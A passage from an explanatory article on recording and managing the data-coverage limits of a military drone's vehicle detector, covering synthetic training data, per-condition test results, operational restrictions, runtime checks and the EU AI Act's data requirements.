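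*Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2*, Van Etten's follow-up project on rare military aircraft, found that synthetic images helped most with the rarest types. The score for one fighter, the MiG-29, rose more than twentyfold, but because the score can't exceed 1, it must have started below 0.05. The better model also used additional altered copies of real images, which may explain some of the improvement. Van Etten warns that synthetic data are no panacea and that some types gained little or nothing. Even the best model did far worse at airfields absent from its training data.

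A more recent experiment is closer to the drone's problem, because its real training images lacked an entire condition. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 1,000 real runway images, all taken by day from an aircraft's camera. They used a commercial flight simulator to make 5,000 day and 5,000 night images of 199 airports. They tested the detectors on real images of eight other airports, 200 taken by day and 200 at night.

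| Training data | Average precision by day | Average precision at night |
|---|---|---|
| Real day images | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic day and night images | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |

Training on synthetic images nearly tripled the night score, but it was still 23 points below the day score. Adding the real day images to the synthetic ones made almost no difference at night. A more elaborate method, which trains the network to represent real and synthetic runways similarly, scored only 43.8.

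The comparison lacks night results for detectors trained with synthetic day images alone. Chigot and colleagues trained such detectors but report their results only by day. Some of the gain at night may therefore come from training on many more airports rather than from the synthetic night images. Lamps also outline a runway at night, and developers of flight simulators have good reason to reproduce them accurately, whereas a truck parked on an unlit street is harder to simulate.

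*Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) re-rendered 15 simulated flights through cities with rain, fog, snow and falling leaves, and in different seasons. The resulting 55,187 images show drones as seen by a surveillance camera. The drone and camera positions stay the same in every version of a scene, so any change in detection comes from the weather or season. Adding the images to training reduced missed drones and false alarms on real images, and worked best alongside a larger, general synthetic dataset.

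The real images in that test show the same places in summer and winter, but they offer little evidence about falling snow because hardly any public dataset contains it. This shortage makes synthetic images attractive but also hard to check. The drone team should make sure that a simulator puts snow on the ground as well as in the air.

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, attributes the gap between synthetic and real performance to differences in objects, surroundings, sensors, backgrounds and the composition of scenes. A common remedy, found in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026), is to train on synthetic images first and then fine-tune on a few real ones. The drone team has a few real images of towns at night, borrowed from another unit with the same camera. With so few, testing is a better use of them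 than fine-tuning, which would leave the team none to test on.

Synthetic images can also hide gaps in the real data. The drone's training data contain at most eight of the twelve combinations of light and terrain. Adding synthetic images of the other four would bring coverage to 100%, but the team would still have no real training images of snow or of a town at night. The team should therefore record whether each image is real or synthetic, and calculate coverage and density ratios for the real images separately.

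### The test results behind the limits

The record of a limitation has to let a reader who wasn't involved decide whether a particular flight is safe. Besides the training shares and a diversity score, the reader needs the operational shares, with their source, and the test results for each slice.

Suppose the customer requires the detector to find at least 70% of vehicles in every condition. The team tests the new version on its own images and the borrowed footage, with these results:

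| Condition in B | Share of flight time | Vehicles tested | Missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no snow | 49.5% | 1,900 | 4% | 3% to 5% |
| Dusk, no snow | 9% | 100 | 8% | 4% to 15% |
| Night over desert | 14% | 200 | 20% | 15% to 26% |
| Night over scrub | 10.5% | 200 | 20% | 15% to 26% |
| Snow by day or dusk | 6.5% | 100 | 12% | 6% to 20% |
| Night over snow | 3.5% | 20 | 45% | 23% to 68% |
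| Night over towns | 7% | 60 | 55% | 42% to 68% |

The shares again assume that light and terrain are independent, and the intervals assume that the vehicles are independent of each other. The team permits a condition if the upper end of its interval is below 30%. Snow by day or dusk passes, although the training data contain no snow. Night over towns clearly fails, so the team excludes it. The team also excludes night over snow, which might meet the requirement, because 20 vehicles are too few to show that it does.

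### The entry for operation B

The full entry consists of the test results above and the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and operation | Vehicle detector, version 2, for operation B only |
| Training shares | 12,000 real images. Light: 79.2% day, 3.3% dusk, 17.5% night. Terrain: 83.3% desert, 15.0% scrub, 1.7% urban, no snow |
| Diversity scores | Lighting 0.26, terrain 0.20 (rescaled inverse Simpson) |
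| Operational shares | Light: 55% day, 10% dusk, 35% night. Terrain: 40% desert, 30% scrub, 20% urban, 10% snow |
| Source of these shares | Customer's flight plan. Logs of similar units put night between 25% and 45%. Nobody has checked whether light and terrain are independent |
| Missing combinations | Towns at night; snow in any light |
| Why they are missing | Permit for towns refused on 3 June; no snow before delivery in October |
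| Expected effect | Misses 9.4% of vehicles in permitted conditions and about 52% in excluded ones |
| Permitted conditions | Day and dusk over all terrain; night over desert and scrub |
| Excluded conditions | Night over towns and night over snow, together 10.5% of flight time (7.5% to 13.5% for the range of night shares) |
| Measures in excluded conditions | The screen shows "detector not searching", and a crew member watches the whole video |
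| Known weaknesses | Only about 40 of the test vehicles by day or dusk were in towns; no data on dust |
| Risk accepted by | Commander of the unit flying B, on 20 September, until 31 March |
| Review | On 31 March, or earlier if night exceeds 45% of a month's flights, the region or camera changes, the permit or snow images arrive, or a crew reports a serious miss |

The person named in the "accepted by" field should have authority over the operation and bear the consequences. The head of the development project can decide that another collection campaign is too expensive, but can't accept the risk of missed vehicles on behalf of the unit that relies on the detector. The acceptance should also have an end date, because without one it tends to remain in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. Here, the date is the end of the first winter, when the team should have images of snow.

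The reasons for the gap matter when the entry is reviewed. If it only listed images of towns at night as "unavailable", nobody would know whom to ask again in spring.

### Why a written limitation is not enough

Writing the entry does not change the detector, and neither does narrowing the operational design domain (ODD). The detector will still miss 55% of vehicles in towns at night.

If the crew uses the detector in all conditions, operation B misses 13.8% of its vehicles. If the crew switches the detector off in the excluded conditions and does nothing else, it misses every vehicle there. The total then rises to

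8.4% + 10.5% = 18.9%

where 8.4% is the contribution of the permitted conditions. On this measure, the restriction has made the operation worse. Its benefit is that the crew no longer mistakes an unmarked picture of a dark street for an empty one. That benefit is real only if the crew then searches the street in some other way, or stays away from it.

If a crew member watches the video and finds 70% of the vehicles in the excluded conditions, the total falls to about 11.5%. The crew member has to watch the whole video, because checking only the detector's boxes would remove false alarms but would not find the vehicles it missed. The 70% figure also needs to be tested, because darkness makes vehicles harder for people to see too. The unit has to plan for about ten and a half hours of close attention for every 100 hours of flight.

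A second model may do better than a person. The unit might have a thermal camera with its own detector, and towns at night are ordinary conditions for that detector. The team should test both detectors on the same vehicles before choosing, and it will then need a reliable way to switch between them.

Lanus, Lee and Freeman set out these options for a sponsor who has a model trained in the desert and a mission coming up in the Arctic:

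- If the training data cover the mission's conditions well enough, use the model.
- If another model's data cover them better, use that one.
- If coverage is lacking in particular areas, alert a human to take over there, and collect or synthesise data to fine-tune the model.

An alert becomes less useful as more of the mission falls in the gap. In operation B, a crew member takes over for about a tenth of the flight time. In the Arctic, snow might lie under nearly every flight, and the alert would hardly ever stop. The crew would then, in effect, be flying without a detector. The sponsor would need another model or new data, or would have to tell the unit that it has no automatic detection for this mission.

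### Checking the ODD in flight

The crew can't be expected to remember that night use is permitted over scrub but not over towns, especially while following a vehicle from one into the other. A runtime check applies this rule automatically. Lanus and Freeman describe a general scheme in which a system detects an anomaly, assesses its severity, and guides the recovery. The drone needs no machine learning for the first step. The clock and satellite position give the height of the sun, a stored map shows where the towns are, and the daily weather report can provide snow cover.

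Such a check needs a margin. If the crew member takes half a minute to start searching and the drone flies at 20 metres per second, the warning has to come at least 600 metres before the town enters the camera's view.

Conditions that nobody recorded, such as dust, call for a check of the images themselves, using embeddings or one of the drift detectors in DataEval. These checks make mistakes, and how much that matters depends on how often the drone leaves its ODD. Suppose a check flags 95% of the images outside the ODD and wrongly flags 5% of those inside it. In operation B, with 10.5% of flight time outside, the share of alarms that are correct is

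0.105 × 0.95 / (0.105 × 0.95 + 0.895 × 0.05) = 69%

In operation A, late take-offs put 0.7% of midwinter flight time into darkness. At that rate, only 12% of the same check's alarms would be correct, and the crew would soon learn to ignore them. Using the clock is therefore better for operation A.

A check of the images that raises no warning doesn't prove that the detector works. There is also little evidence from actual use. Lanus and Freeman write that researchers have demonstrated combinatorial coverage mainly in tests before deployment, and that using it for monitoring after deployment is still a proposal.

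### Noticing that operations have changed

The entry for operation B assumes that 35% of flying takes place at night, and someone has to compare that figure with the mission logs. Suppose the unit makes 40 flights a month, each short enough to count as either day or night, and the entry requires a review if more than 18 of them (45%) take place at night. While the true share remains 35%, chance alone triggers a review in about 7% of months, or less than once a year on average. If the share rises to 50%, there is a 68% chance that the first month's logs will trigger a review. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more unnecessary reviews.

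The logs show only changes in recorded factors, so the team should also compare new images with the training set from time to time. DataEval's developers advise users to investigate a detected change before retraining. The software can show which features differ most, and this helps the team tell a change of season from a new camera. If the change also lowers performance, retraining is justified. A month of darker images from night flights over desert may need no action, since the detector has passed its test in those conditions.

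### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act includes a similar comparison between data and operations. The drone in the example would be exempt, since the European Commission lists systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes as exempt. That might change if the developer adapted the detector for another customer, such as a border agency. The system could then count as high-risk, in which case the Act's data requirements would apply.

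Three of them are in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the current text with the amendments of 2026:

- **Article 10(2)(h):** developers must identify data gaps that prevent compliance, and how they can address them.
- **Article 10(3):** the data for training, validation and testing must suit the system's intended purpose and represent it sufficiently. They must also contain no errors and have no gaps, but only "to the best extent possible".
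- **Article 10(4):** the data must take into account the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is meant to work, as far as the intended purpose requires.

None of these requires an even spread. The data is judged against the intended purpose, so a detector sold only for daytime desert patrols could comply with a diversity score of 0.05. The wording is stricter about gaps than DataEval's rule. On a plain reading, "to the best extent possible" softens the requirements that data be complete and free of errors, but not the requirement that it be sufficiently representative. A developer who can't collect images of towns at night may therefore have to exclude those settings from the intended purpose, because documenting the gap would not be enough.

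Under Article 42(1), a high-risk system is presumed to comply with Article 10(4) if its developers trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting of its intended use (European Commission, *Article 42*). For a civilian version of operation B, the presumption would probably not extend to snow by day, because the team has tested the system on that condition but not trained it on it. The developer would then have to demonstrate compliance in another way. The presumption does not cover Article 10(3).

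The record would supply much of what the customer must receive under the European Commission's *Article 13*. Instructions for use must state the system's tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. They must also cover risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a crew that keeps trusting the detector when a pursuit leads into a town at night. The instructions must also include measures for human oversight and, where appropriate, information about the datasets.

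These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 10 and 13 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. Systems put on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

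The amendment did not postpone Article 42, which has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The article therefore creates a presumption of compliance with a requirement that does not yet bind anyone. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management.

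If another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, for example by giving an existing detector a new purpose, the amendment also requires the original provider to tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes". The amended Article 25(2), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts original providers who clearly stated that their system should not be turned into a high-risk one.

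For the military drone, the US Department of Defense's ethical principles are more relevant. As Lanus and Freeman summarise them, the "reliable" principle requires AI systems to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested throughout their life. The "governable" principle requires that systems can detect unintended behaviour and disengage. A list of permitted and excluded conditions helps to satisfy the first principle, and a runtime check with a way to switch off the detector helps to satisfy the second. The principles do not specify how much testing is enough.

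### Whether teams keep such records

Part of this information can go in data cards and model cards, the standard formats for describing datasets and models. Lanus, Lee and Freeman propose listing missing combinations in data cards, and the most influential condition factors and performance by coverage in model cards. Neither card is tied to one operation, so a team would still have to add the operational shares, the excluded conditions and the name of whoever accepted the risk.

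Practice seems to lag behind the available documentation formats. Lanus and Freeman list poor use of best practices for documenting data, models and evaluations as one reason AI systems are insufficiently tested. They also warn that developers may reuse a pretrained model in an environment it doesn't suit without being told its known risks. They give no figures for how often either happens.

In a survey of drone-detection datasets, Lenhard and colleagues tried to establish the weather and season in 11 public datasets of real images. They could not determine the season for four of them from the available information, and for one of those four they could not determine the weather either. Two others were described as containing rain or snow, but this mostly meant overcast skies or snow on the ground. The sample is small, and the survey aimed to find gaps in weather coverage rather than to audit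 documentation. Still, a team that built its detector on one of the four datasets without a known season could not fill in the training shares for season, which is among the easiest parts of the entry.
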